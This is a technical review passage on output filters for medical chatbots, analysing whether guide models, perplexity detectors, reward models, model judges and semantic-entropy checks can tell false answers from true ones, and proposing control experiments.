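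PRISM-DPO ("direct preference optimization") learns from pairs, each with a medical answer $y_m$ and an off-topic answer $y_o$:

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{G(y_m)}{G_0(y_m)} - \beta \log\frac{G(y_o)}{G_0(y_o)}\right)\right].$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This loss falls when training raises the probability of the medical answer relative to that of the off-topic answer, and it levels off once the gap is wide.

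PRISM-BC ("binary classification") does without token probabilities. It adds an output layer that gives the whole answer a single score $s(y)$, and trains it with the usual loss for a classifier,

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[z \log \sigma(s(y)) + (1-z)\log(1-\sigma(s(y)))\big],$$

where $z$ is 1 for medical answers and 0 for off-topic ones. (The formula in the paper lacks the first logarithm, presumably through a misprint.)

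None of the four objectives uses medical answers labelled as false, so any sensitivity to falsehood would have to come mainly from pretraining.

### A certificate from a single score

VALID's limit on each answer, $2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y)$, still holds when PRISM-BC's score replaces $G(y)$, even though that score is not the probability of a text. Emde and colleagues' proof requires only that $G(y)$ is never negative and that no prompt can change it. The proof doesn't use the fact that a language model's probabilities for all possible texts add up to 1. An operator can therefore replace $G(y)$ with any positive score that the prompt can't change.

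The size of the limit means less, though. Suppose the operator assigns a score of 1 to the verdict "medical" and 0.001 per token to the verdict "off-topic". At $k = 0$ with one attempt, the ten-token answer C (the tax deadline) has a limit of $10^{-30}$. If the operator chooses one in a million per token instead, the limit drops to $10^{-60}$, although the filter makes nearly the same decisions. A filter that blocked every answer the classifier labeled off-topic would have a limit of zero for those answers, whatever the prompt, because the classifier reads only the answer. The operator needs to know how often the classifier mislabels an answer, and a tiny limit doesn't measure that.

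Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they turn the classifier's score into $G(y)$. Their results do show how loosely constriction and detection are connected. When they replaced the Llama guide with a Qwen model of 0.6 billion parameters, PRISM-BC's median constriction on off-topic answers rose from 3,217 to 54,580, but detection, already almost perfect, did not improve. (These figures must be logarithms. The untuned model's figure is negative, which is impossible for a ratio of two probabilities. Zhang and colleagues don't give the base, but Emde and colleagues used 10.)

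### Off-topic answers, plain and disguised

The pretrained guides did very well at their main task, telling medical answers from off-topic ones. On answers taken from the datasets, PRISM-BC refused all the off-topic answers and only 0.1% of the medical ones. The original VALID guide, trained on 200,000 examples, refused 92% of the off-topic answers and 2.7% of the medical ones. PRISM-BC also had AUCs of at least 0.998 on two collections of real chatbot conversations that it was not trained on. On one of these, LMSYS-Chat-1M, only PRISM-GA and PRISM-BC achieved a meaningful certificate while refusing fewer than 20% of good medical answers.

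The maths problems disguised as medical stories were a harder test of whether a filter could judge topic. Zhang and colleagues report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of bad answers a filter catches with the share of its refusals that are correct. VALID scored 0.482 and PRISM-BC scored 1.0.

VALID's F1 of 0.482 makes it look worse than it was. It released 14% of the disguised problems and refused 17% of the genuine answers. With those error rates, the F1 implies about ten genuine answers for each disguised problem, so two in three of its refusals were wrong. With equal numbers of each, the same error rates would give an F1 of about 0.85. The AUC, which doesn't depend on the proportions, fell from 0.982 on ordinary maths to 0.914 on the disguised problems. The medical style partly hid the topic from VALID, but not from PRISM-BC. PRISM-BC's median constriction was 1,327 on ordinary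 maths and 444 on the disguised problems, which were therefore closer to medicine but still far from the threshold.

### False medical answers

To test for falsehood, Zhang and colleagues inverted the correct answers in PubMedQA and had LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct write "convincing but false explanations" for the inverted versions. Like B, these answers stay on the subject and sound right. The table compares their results with those for off-topic answers from the datasets.

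| Guide | AUC, off-topic | AUC, false medical | Median log constriction, off-topic | Median log constriction, false medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned LLaMA | 0.286 | 0.841 | −365 | 2.4 |
| VALID, 20,000 examples | 0.995 | 0.737 | 183 | 0.05 |
| VALID, 200,000 examples | 0.990 | 0.801 | 155 | 2.1 |
| PRISM-GA | 0.997 | 0.835 | 14,997 | 4.3 |
| PRISM-NPO | 0.997 | 0.852 | 94 | 3.9 |
| PRISM-DPO | 0.996 | 0.860 | 48 | 6.0 |
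| PRISM-BC | 1.000 | 0.924 | 3,217 | 6.1 |

Skill at spotting off-topic answers doesn't carry over to spotting false ones. The untuned model usually ranks off-topic answers above medical ones, yet it beats both VALID guides on false answers. PRISM-GA's training raised the AUC on off-topic answers from 0.286 to 0.997 but barely changed the AUC on false ones, which went from 0.841 to 0.835. Zhang and colleagues suggest that gradient ascent may have damaged the model's factual reasoning, but this drop is too small to need an explanation.

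PRISM-BC is the best guide in both tests, but it rejects false answers by a much smaller margin than off-topic ones. Its median constriction on false answers is about one five-hundredth of that on off-topic answers, so a typical false answer only just missed the threshold. If that answer had 100 tokens, raising $k$ by about 0.2 bits per token would let it through, even if the logarithms are to base 10. Among off-topic answers, PRISM-BC's best threshold was −1.1 for ordinary maths and 12.8 for the disguised problems, and it separated both from medicine almost perfectly.

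An operator has to choose one threshold for all answers, and Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they kept the threshold from the off-topic tests or picked a new one for the false answers. The F1 scores are 0.585 and 0.637 for the two VALID guides and 0.799 for PRISM-BC. If the test had equal numbers of true and false answers, a filter that refused everything would score 0.667, better than either VALID guide, and a filter that stopped 80% of the false answers and refused 20% of the true ones would score 0.8, close to PRISM-BC. That score is a large improvement on VALID, but refusing 20% of true answers is still a lot for a health service.

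### Truth or authorship

Zhang and colleagues read these results as evidence about a guide's factual knowledge, but the guides may have been partly detecting whether a machine wrote each answer. A Llama model wrote all the false explanations. Most of the training texts that PRISM learned to reject were also machine-written, and another Llama model wrote a third of the total. If people wrote the true answers, a detector of machine style would score well without any medical knowledge.

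The paper doesn't identify who wrote the true answers. The most likely source is PubMedQA, since Zhang and colleagues used its answers in their first off-topic test. Its long answers are the conclusions researchers wrote for their own abstracts, and they average about 43 words in the labelled set (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019, *PubMedQA*). One begins "Our study indicated that". A chatbot explaining why a treatment fails would probably write more and wouldn't mention "our study".

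Fake news detectors have made this mistake before. In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) trained detectors on true articles by people and on false articles by both people and ChatGPT, so every machine-written article in the training data was false. One detector, RoBERTa-large, recognised 99.9% of ChatGPT's false celebrity stories but only 78% of the human-written ones. When ChatGPT paraphrased true stories, the detector classified only 24% of the paraphrases correctly. After Su and colleagues added such paraphrases to the training data, it classified 91% correctly and also got better at catching false stories by people.

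PRISM's training data have a similar imbalance. Nearly all the machine-written texts are examples to reject, unless the medical examples included some of $L$'s answers, as part of VALID's training did.

#### Signs that authorship matters

The untuned guide's AUC of 0.841 is hard to explain by medical knowledge, because the guide would usually have to favour the truth more strongly than $L$ does. That would be surprising, because the guide has one billion parameters and doesn't receive the question, while $L$, a model from the same family, has eight billion and does receive it.

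Authorship accounts for the result more easily. On average, a language model gives its own writing a higher log-likelihood than any other model gives it. The false explanations came from LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, and $L$ is also LLaMA-3-8B, so $L$'s probability for them should be high relative to the guide's whether they are true or false. Nothing comparable holds for text by people. (The mathematical guarantee applies only if $L$ scores a text after the same prompt that produced it, and Zhang and colleagues don't say which prompt they used.)

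PRISM-BC's result also looks high for the task. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.924 corresponds to sorting about 84% of the answers correctly. Jin and colleagues report that a single human annotator who had read the abstract without its conclusion chose the right label (yes, no or maybe) for 78% of questions. $L$ scored 72.5% when given the same text. PRISM-BC was given neither the abstract nor the question. The comparison is rough, because "maybe" makes the labelling task harder, and an explanation of a false claim may contain an implausible mechanism that shows the claim is false. Still, many PubMedQA questions concern the outcome of one particular study, which a small model is unlikely to have memorised.

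A separate medical test supports the same conclusion. In *MedHallu*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a Qwen model write false answers to PubMedQA questions, kept each within 10% of the true answer's length, and asked other models to identify them. Without the abstract, GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.737, and three models with two to three billion parameters scored between 0.50 and 0.61. PRISM-BC's F1 of 0.799 came from a one-billion-parameter model. Pandit and colleagues made their test harder by favouring false answers that had already fooled at least one model, and about three-quarters of the errors in the false answers were misreadings of the question. On the easiest third or so of the false answers, GPT-4o reached 0.844. Unlike PRISM-BC, however, the models in that test had no special training to reject machine-written text.

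Inverting the answers may also have given the guides an easier clue. In PubMedQA's 1,000 labelled questions, 55% of the answers are "yes", 34% are "no" and 11% are "maybe". After inversion, most of the false answers are negative, while most of the true ones are positive. In the part of the dataset that supplied the training examples, 93% of the answers are "yes". With the "maybe" items excluded, a guide that had learned only that medical conclusions are usually positive would get an AUC of about 0.62. The VALID guides could have used this clue too.

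#### Signs that authorship isn't everything

PRISM-BC accepted 91.4% of the medical answers that $L$ wrote, so it doesn't simply reject machine-written text. It did reject far more of them than of the dataset's own answers (8.6% against 0.1%), as one would expect if machine style counted against an answer. However, VALID's rejection rate also rose, from 2.7% to 9.4%, even though its guide had no rejection examples from which to learn to reject machine style.

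A Llama model wrote both the disguised maths problems and the false medical answers, but PRISM-BC placed the maths problems much further past the threshold (a median of 444 against 6). That difference must come from something other than authorship, most likely the topic. But a small effect of authorship would be enough to explain the falsehood result, because with the topic held constant, an AUC of 0.924 requires only that machine-written answers usually score slightly worse than human ones.

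Some evidence suggests that $L$'s own writing doesn't always get a worse ratio. VALID's best threshold was lower for answers that $L$ wrote (3.7 bits per token) than for answers from the datasets (4.8). These thresholds also depend on the off-topic answers, so they don't show how authorship affects medical text alone.

### A control that would decide it

The way to separate the two explanations is to have one model write both the true and the false explanations. An experimenter would:

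1. Take PubMedQA questions with a clear answer, half of them "yes" and half "no".
2. Have the same model argue for the right answer and for the wrong one, with otherwise identical instructions.
3. Match each pair for length.
4. Check against the abstracts that the "true" texts are true and the "false" ones false.
5. Measure the AUC again, without retraining the guide.

If PRISM-BC still scored about 0.92, it would be responding to something in the content. If it dropped to 0.6, most of the original result would have come from authorship, length or the excess of "yes" answers. A second comparison, between true answers by people and true answers by the model, would measure the effect of authorship directly:

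| Good answers | Bad answers | Differ in truth | Differ in author |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's true answers | Llama's false answers | yes | yes |
| Llama's true answers | Llama's false answers | yes | no |
| People's true answers | Llama's true answers | no | yes |

The first row is the published test, if its true answers came from PubMedQA. Zhang and colleagues could estimate the third row's result without collecting new data, because they already have PRISM-BC's scores for the dataset's medical answers and for $L$'s. The estimate would be rough because some of $L$'s answers are wrong. Another option is to have people write false answers in a chatbot's style, as *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) did for questions about images.

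Matching for length is necessary because length alone can be a strong clue to which answers are false. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that simple measures of length often detected false answers as well as more sophisticated methods, since the false answers tended to be longer. Another check is to train a simple classifier on the texts alone, as *PARALLAX* did to measure how much of a benchmark could be solved from surface wording. If such a classifier does well on the matched pairs, the answers within them still differ in style.

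The labels need checking because a model told to mislead doesn't always write something false. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), two annotators examined 150 news items that models had generated as misleading content. They judged 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none verifiably false. An inverted PubMedQA answer is more likely to be wrong, because it contradicts a published conclusion. But the conclusion of one small study can be mistaken, and Zhang and colleagues don't report checking the explanations.

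Even a good result on the matched pairs would apply only to falsehoods that a model wrote on request. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) argues that such falsehoods inevitably differ from the errors models make in real conversations. A health chatbot that gets aspirin wrong hasn't been asked for a false answer, and $L$ may word its unintended mistakes exactly as it words its correct answers.

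## The same failure in other automatic filters

Several other automatic filters respond to how a text reads, as guide models do. Engineers use their scores to flag unusual inputs, choose training text, reward a model during training and grade its answers. Some of these scores contain information about truth, but a false answer in a favoured style can often score higher than a true one.

### Detectors of unusual text

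A program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative may fail on text unlike the reviews it learned from, so engineers try to detect such text. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, divided a text's features into semantic ones, which bear on the label the program must assign, and background ones, which don't. A text can be unusual in either way. In a film review, "best" is semantic and "movie" is background. Going from film reviews to book reviews is mainly a background shift, because people praise books and films in much the same words. Giving a program trained on five news topics a story on a sixth is a semantic shift.

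They then compared two detectors. One was a small language model, GPT-2, fine-tuned on the normal text, which treated high perplexity as a sign of unusual text. The other used the sorting program's confidence in its best label, on the assumption that the program would be less sure about unusual text. These are some of the AUCs:

| Normal text | Unusual text | Main shift | Perplexity | Confidence |
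|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | Yelp reviews of businesses | background | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Short film reviews | Long film reviews | background | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| Five news topics | 36 other news topics | semantic | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Four kinds of encyclopedia article | Ten other kinds | semantic | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Long film reviews | Reviews edited to reverse the verdict | semantic | 0.54 | 0.64 |

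Perplexity depends on every word in a text, and most words are background. Confidence depends mainly on the features that affect the label.

Style may explain why perplexity scored low on news topics even though VALID succeeded against off-topic answers. The news stories all came from one outlet, HuffPost, and probably had a similar style. But the trivia answers that VALID rejected differed from medical answers in style and vocabulary as well as subject.

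The last row is closest to the difference between answers A and B (aspirin reduces or raises the risk of a second heart attack). People edited each review as little as possible to reverse its verdict, and perplexity did barely better than guessing. That isn't quite a failure, because the normal collection already contained both favourable and unfavourable reviews, so a reversed review isn't strange. But the edits did leave traces, and a simple word-counting classifier trained on some of the edited reviews reached 0.78.

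The confidence method does better on semantic shifts, but it wouldn't solve the problem of false answers. A program that sorted medical answers by specialty would assign A and B to cardiology with equal confidence.

Perplexity also fails on repetitive text. In one test, each odd text consisted of a sentence followed by a copy with one word changed to its antonym. Perplexity had an AUC of 0.05, meaning it nearly always rated these texts as more normal than the normal ones, because the second sentence was so easy to predict from the first. Emde and colleagues saw the same effect in their certified limits, the worst of which came from texts that repeated a phrase.

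These models had just over 100 million parameters, which is small even compared with VALID's medical guide. When Arora and colleagues tried models about three times larger, the larger classifier did much better on a background shift, but the results on a semantic shift hardly changed.

### Filters for training text

Developers also filter the text that language models learn from. Nobody can check billions of web pages for truth, so these filters mostly rely on signs of quality that are easier to check, such as complete sentences or a resemblance to text developers already trust. A well-edited page of health misinformation can have all of these signs.

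*Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) searched training collections for pairs of keywords from disputed medical claims. In some collections, a substantial share of the documents promoted unverified or debunked claims, and models seemed more likely to repeat a claim when more documents supported it. This is only indirect evidence about filters, since it doesn't show how much misinformation they had already removed. Keyword searches are also imprecise. A search for masks and oxygenation in C4, a cleaned-up copy of part of the web, mostly returned unrelated pages, such as ones about spa treatments.

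Most of the models in that study refuted false claims when asked directly about the evidence, with 85% of their answers denying the claim and 10% supporting it. The wording of the question could change this. All the models denied there was any evidence of microchips in vaccines, but when asked *how* vaccines contain microchips, two older models, Alpaca and Flan-T5, gave technical-sounding explanations.

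Other filters use stylometry, which infers authorship from writing style. This could catch false news if machines wrote all the false stories and people wrote all the true ones. The fake news detectors that Su and colleagues trained on such unbalanced data learned to use authorship as a shortcut. But even a perfect authorship detector would reject every true story written by a machine and accept every false one written by a person. In a chatbot, the same model writes every answer, so authorship gives no information about truth.

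Developers sometimes filter training data with reward models too (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025, *RewardBench 2*). A reward model learns from examples of good and bad answers, unlike a detector of unusual text.

### Reward models

A reward model takes a question and an answer and scores the answer as a proxy for human preference. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which a person or another program has marked the better one. They then use its scores to train a language model or to pick the best of several answers.

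In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested whether such scores follow correctness or style. For general factual questions, they had GPT-4o write a correct answer, then used a jailbreak to make it add factual errors. People checked that the answers were correct or false as intended. GPT-4o also produced each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every correct version with every false version gives nine comparisons per question. The styles match in three, the correct answer has the fancier style in three, and the false answer has it in the other three.

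This meets most of the conditions of the control that the PRISM test lacked, since one model writes both the true and the false answers and people check them. (Tests of maths, code and safety used the same nine comparisons, with other ways of producing the bad answers.)

Truth can have little effect on a reward model's score. One reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence answer about the Schrödinger's cat thought experiment. The answer mentioned "quantum superposition", and replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made it false but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the false sentence raised its score to 4.66.

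The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which some of the models scored the correct answer higher. Guessing would give 50%.

| Reward model | Correct answer fancier | Styles match | False answer fancier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (best overall) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| Mistral-RM-for-RAFT (20th overall) | 88.4 | 66.5 | 33.1 |

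Liu and colleagues describe 46.6% as the average for state-of-the-art models, but it is the score of a single model, the one that ranked first overall. The average over the top 20 is nearly the same, at 46.0%, but individual scores range from 33.1% to 69.4%, and seven of the 20 models did better than guessing.

SOLAR did worse than the others when the correct answer had the fancier style, so it is apparently biased toward plain, short answers. Its top score in the last column therefore isn't evidence that it is better at identifying correct answers. The middle column is a better measure of sensitivity to correctness, and SOLAR scored lower than Skywork there.

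These figures are averages over all four subjects, and the factual part of the benchmark is small, with fewer than 200 questions. In the safety part, the better answer is often a refusal, which is easy to recognise. When style favoured the wrong answer, the best model scored only 28% in maths and 31% in code. Length isn't purely a matter of style, because a detailed answer usually gives more information than a short one.

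Scoring correctness and length separately may not solve the problem. Nemotron-340B-Reward gives separate scores, but Liu and colleagues found that its correctness scores clearly separated good answers from bad ones only on safety questions. In maths and code, the scores of good and bad answers overlapped heavily.

#### Later models

Newer reward models are much better at recognising facts. Malik and colleagues ask a model to pick the one accurate answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. On 475 factual questions from real users, the best model, LMUnit, scored 87.2%. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 84.6%, compared with 69.9% for the earlier Skywork model that led RM-Bench. LMUnit's score means that it would prefer the accurate answer in 87% to 96% of pairwise comparisons with an inaccurate one, depending on how many of the three inaccurate answers it ranks above the accurate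 one when it picks wrongly.

These scores don't show that the style problem has gone away, because the test doesn't vary style and correctness independently, and the accurate answers may have been better written. The test also excluded answers when two language models disagreed about their accuracy, which probably removed some of the subtlest errors. The inaccurate answers mix natural mistakes with errors a model was told to make, so a high score could hide a weakness on the natural mistakes, which matter more for a health chatbot.

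*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports an RM-Bench test of a reward model based on Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter language model. The reward model scored 42.4% when style favoured the wrong answer. The researchers trace such biases to the training data. In public collections of human preferences, the preferred answer is the longer one 56 to 63% of the time, and reward models exaggerate this modest tendency.

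They estimated how each training pair affected the model's performance on the different parts of RM-Bench, changed the weights of the pairs accordingly and trained the model again:

| | Correct answer fancier | Styles match | False answer fancier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training data | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| Reweighted training data | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 |

A rough model helps to interpret these numbers. Suppose that being correct adds $t$ to an answer's lead over its rival, that having the fancier style adds $s$, and that everything else is bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 1. If $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that such noise falls below $z$, the three columns should be

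$$\Phi(t+s), \quad \Phi(t), \quad \Phi(t-s).$$

For the original model, the middle column gives a $t$ of about 0.54, and the gap between the outer columns gives an $s$ of about 0.67, so style mattered more than correctness. Reweighting cut the effect of style by about two-thirds, to an $s$ of about 0.23, and barely changed the effect of correctness, with $t$ at about 0.50. The fit is loose, with errors of up to four percentage points. Some improvement on RM-Bench was to be expected, because the intervention used the benchmark's own questions to choose the weights. On RewardBench 2, the model's score fell by 1.4 points.

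Attempts to remove a bias can also reverse it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five reward models short and long versions of correct answers to school maths problems. An older model favoured the long versions. The developers of several newer models had curated the training data to remove this preference, but those models penalised long answers so much that they tended to prefer shorter wrong ones.

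The same five models scored answers lower for expressing uncertainty. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. This would be a serious flaw in a medical filter, because an honest medical answer often has to express doubt.

Reward models also favoured or penalised answers that resembled the writing of particular language models. Fein and colleagues reduced the length and uncertainty biases by removing a single direction from a reward model's internal activations, but this kind of fix worked poorly for the authorship bias. PRISM-BC is designed like many reward models, which makes it more plausible that authorship affected its result on false medical answers.

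### Language models as judges

Developers can also ask a language model whether an answer is good. In the test by Wu and Aji, GPT-4 preferred fluent answers with a small factual error over correct answers with spelling mistakes. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of this practice in medicine, describes the same weakness in later work. A model acting as judge may reward fluent writing despite factual errors, mistake clear organisation for completeness, and treat an assertive tone as professional credibility.

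Giving the judge an answer key helps with some of this. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), model judges usually accepted misspelt medical terms if the intended term was recognisable, so they would probably accept answer D, the misspelt version of A. But they also tended to accept any answer that contained the expected fact, even if another part had a significant defect. Such a judge might pass an answer that correctly recommends aspirin but gives a dangerous dose.

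Model judges can disagree with experts for other reasons too. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, had three language models take the qualifying exam for a Polish tribunal on public contracts. None passed the written part, and the model judges' assessments often differed from the official examiners'.

#### On topic and wrong

The most direct evidence that staying on topic is a weak indicator of truth comes from a study of legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 language models 737 questions that needed a written answer. Model judges scored each answer from 0 to 1 on relevancy, meaning how directly it addressed the question, and on correctness, meaning how well it agreed with an expert's answer.

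The models' average relevancy scores were between 0.73 and 0.82, but none had an average correctness score above 0.451. Over all 11,055 answers, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. Across the 15 models it was −0.46, so models with higher relevancy scores tended to have lower correctness scores, although with so few models this could be chance.

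Relevancy here is close to what a topic filter is meant to measure, although VALID's guide doesn't take the question as input. Manrique and colleagues warn against using relevancy or coherence to decide which legal answers to release, and their data support the warning. But nearly all the answers were on topic, and a correlation tends to be low when one score hardly varies. A completely irrelevant answer would presumably also be wrong.

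The correctness score measures overlap with the expert's answer, so a score of 0.45 doesn't mean that 45% of the answers were right. Automatic scoring can also be harsher than human scoring. On a smaller sample, another model judge rated 8.8% of answers as useful to a practising lawyer, while human experts rated 41.8% as useful.

One surface feature, length, was somewhat informative. Longer answers tended to be more correct, with a rank correlation of 0.21 across answers and 0.78 across models. Manrique and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more and that the extra correct content raises their scores. A filter that favoured long answers would have done somewhat better than chance on this benchmark, but a false answer could easily have been padded to pass it.

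### Sentence patterns that override meaning

A model may also rely on style when it reads the question. Shaib and colleagues trained OLMo-2 models on facts in subject-specific sentence patterns and found that replacing key words with antonyms hardly changed the answers. They also tested the opposite change, keeping the fact but using a sentence pattern from another subject. For example, they asked about a country in the pattern the model had learned for artistic genres.

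These are the shares of expected answers from the largest model, with 13 billion parameters:

| Wording of the prompt | Subject's own pattern | Another subject's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 0.13 | 0.24 |

The model gave the expected answer far more often when a prompt had the wrong meaning in the familiar pattern than when it had the right meaning in an unfamiliar one. A filter that behaved like this would accept B and refuse D. But the pattern alone wasn't enough, since random words in the same pattern usually failed to produce the expected answer.

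The high score for antonyms is a little ambiguous. Someone who read "Where is Paris undefined?" might assume the questioner had made a mistake and answer "France". The drop for unfamiliar patterns is harder to dismiss, because those prompts still had a sensible meaning.

The effect also varies between models that had no such special training. On a sentiment task, an off-the-shelf OLMo-2 fell from 0.85 to 0.48 when synonym prompts used another task's pattern. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, Llama-4-Maverick fell only from 0.84 to 0.81.

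### False claims in clinical prose

In medicine, the question is whether a false claim is more convincing in a doctor's language than in a patient's. The *Lancet Digital Health* study of hospital notes and Reddit posts may be an example. According to Mount Sinai, several models accepted a false instruction in one of the notes for patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk.

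*Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* cites the study as evidence for "clinical language shielding", in which medical terms and plausible reasoning protect a false claim from scrutiny. That may well happen, but the notes and the Reddit posts contained different falsehoods, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of language.

The study also varied the wording of its prompts, and Reuters reports that models agreed with false information more often when the user claimed to be a senior clinician who endorsed it. This still doesn't test style alone, because a doctor's endorsement is a reason to believe a medical claim, even if a poor one in this case.

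*This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) has a more suitable design. It phrases medical questions in both technical and plain language and compares how closely the answers agree with the evidence. However, it varies the language of the patient's question rather than of a claim that the model has to judge.

A cleaner experiment would write a true and a false version of each claim, each in both clinical and casual language. If models accepted the false version more often when it was clinical, this would show that clinical language makes that falsehood more convincing. Comparing the two true versions would show whether clinical language also helps true claims, and so whether it makes models worse at telling true from false or just more willing to accept everything.

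*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) already provides half of the material, with 6,962 true claims from clinical trials and a matching false version of each. One true claim is that vitamin A significantly increases iron in the blood compared with a placebo, and the false version changes "increases" to "decreases". Researchers would only need to rewrite both versions of each claim in casual language and check that the meaning stayed the same.

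### Missing signals and mixed signals

How to fix a filter depends on what it learned from. A perplexity detector, like VALID's guide, learns without labels for truth, so changing its threshold can't add information about which answers are true.

Reward models get information about truth because people often prefer correct answers, but those answers also tend to be longer. Better-balanced data can reduce the influence of style without making the model more sensitive to truth, as the nearly unchanged middle column in Wang and colleagues' results shows.

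Pairs like the vitamin A claims could supply a cleaner signal, because a filter can't tell them apart by tone, length or formatting. But if most of the true claims reported an increase, a filter could use that as a shortcut, like the excess of "yes" answers in PubMedQA. Researchers would have to balance increases and decreases among the true claims before concluding that a filter can tell true claims from false ones.

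## Checks that use the model's own knowledge

A model that has written that low-dose aspirin raises the risk of a second heart attack (answer B) may well write on the next attempt that it reduces the risk (answer A). Researchers have tried to detect falsehoods by comparing several answers from one model, by asking the model whether its answer is true, and by reading its internal activations. These checks need no outside source and, unlike VALID's guide, can take the question into account. They could therefore in principle accept "Once a day" for aspirin and reject it for methotrexate.

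### Agreement between samples

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, start from the idea that a model without the relevant knowledge will give different answers on different attempts. When they asked a model for the target of the drug sotorasib, it sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one, although the instructions were identical. They call such arbitrary errors confabulations. (*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the same word for nearly the opposite, an error that survives every rewording of the question.)

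Their score, semantic entropy, takes three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-3.5 make these judgements.
3. Work out each group's share of the answers, $p_c$, and compute

$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c.$$

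Suppose the model answers seven times out of ten that aspirin reduces the risk, twice that it makes no difference and once that it raises the risk. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 if each had a different meaning. This version counts every answer equally, while the standard version weights each answer by its probability under the model. The two perform about equally well.

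This check has an advantage over a style filter because it groups answers by meaning. Answers A and D (the misspelt version of A) would go into one group and B into another, however similar A and B look. Across 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.790. The average was 0.691 for entropy computed from the exact wording, which treats every rephrasing as a disagreement.

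The grouping can be too strict. One model gave a correct launch year, but some of its other answers included the day and month. A year alone doesn't entail a full date, so the answers fell into separate groups and the score wrongly indicated a confabulation.

A more basic limitation is that the score describes the question rather than the answer the user receives. In the aspirin example, the score is 0.80 whether the chatbot gives "reduces" or "raises", so any threshold accepts both or rejects both. An operator could release the most common answer instead. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) examined votes over 16 answers to each of 150 competition maths questions. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was often absent from all 16. Further reasoning by the same model rarely changed the result, while running programs fixed more errors than it introduced.

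#### Errors that a model repeats

Ten identical answers have a semantic entropy of zero even if all ten are wrong. Suppose a model learned mostly from older medical texts and always gives the outdated advice that healthy older people should start taking aspirin every day. A check based on semantic entropy would accept this advice. A user could cause the same problem by telling the model to answer B, since it might then write B every time.

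Farquhar and colleagues state that their method, semantic entropy, doesn't cover consistent errors. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this limitation in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's default answer. Semantic entropy separated other errors from correct answers with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, but its AUCs for self-consistent errors were 0.36 to 0.54, no better than guessing.

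Among Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors. The average of 0.790 comes from models released in 2023 or earlier, so it probably overstates how useful semantic entropy would be with a stronger model.

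#### Long answers

To check a paragraph with many claims, Farquhar and colleagues split it into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this method detected errors better than asking GPT-4 about each claim.

Errors that follow other errors may be harder to catch. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied long answers by four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. False claims that directly followed another false claim had 28 to 34% lower semantic entropy, on average, than those that began a run of false claims. The follow-on claims were also nearly four times as common. Snel and Oh found a similar pattern for single tokens, where the first token of a false passage is the surprising one. Chakrabarti's averages only compare false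 claims with each other, so they don't show how many would pass as true.

### Asking the model

A check that takes less computation is to show the model its answer again and ask whether it is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) give the model a question, a proposed answer, and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". The score, P(True), is the probability the model gives to option A as the next token, so the model doesn't have to write anything. Later users of the method often divide this probability by the total for both options, so if A has a probability of 0.6 and B has 0.2, P(True) is 0.75.

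This is still a next-token probability, like the ones a guide computes, but it is for a verdict on the answer rather than for the answer's words, so an unusual drug name doesn't lower it directly.

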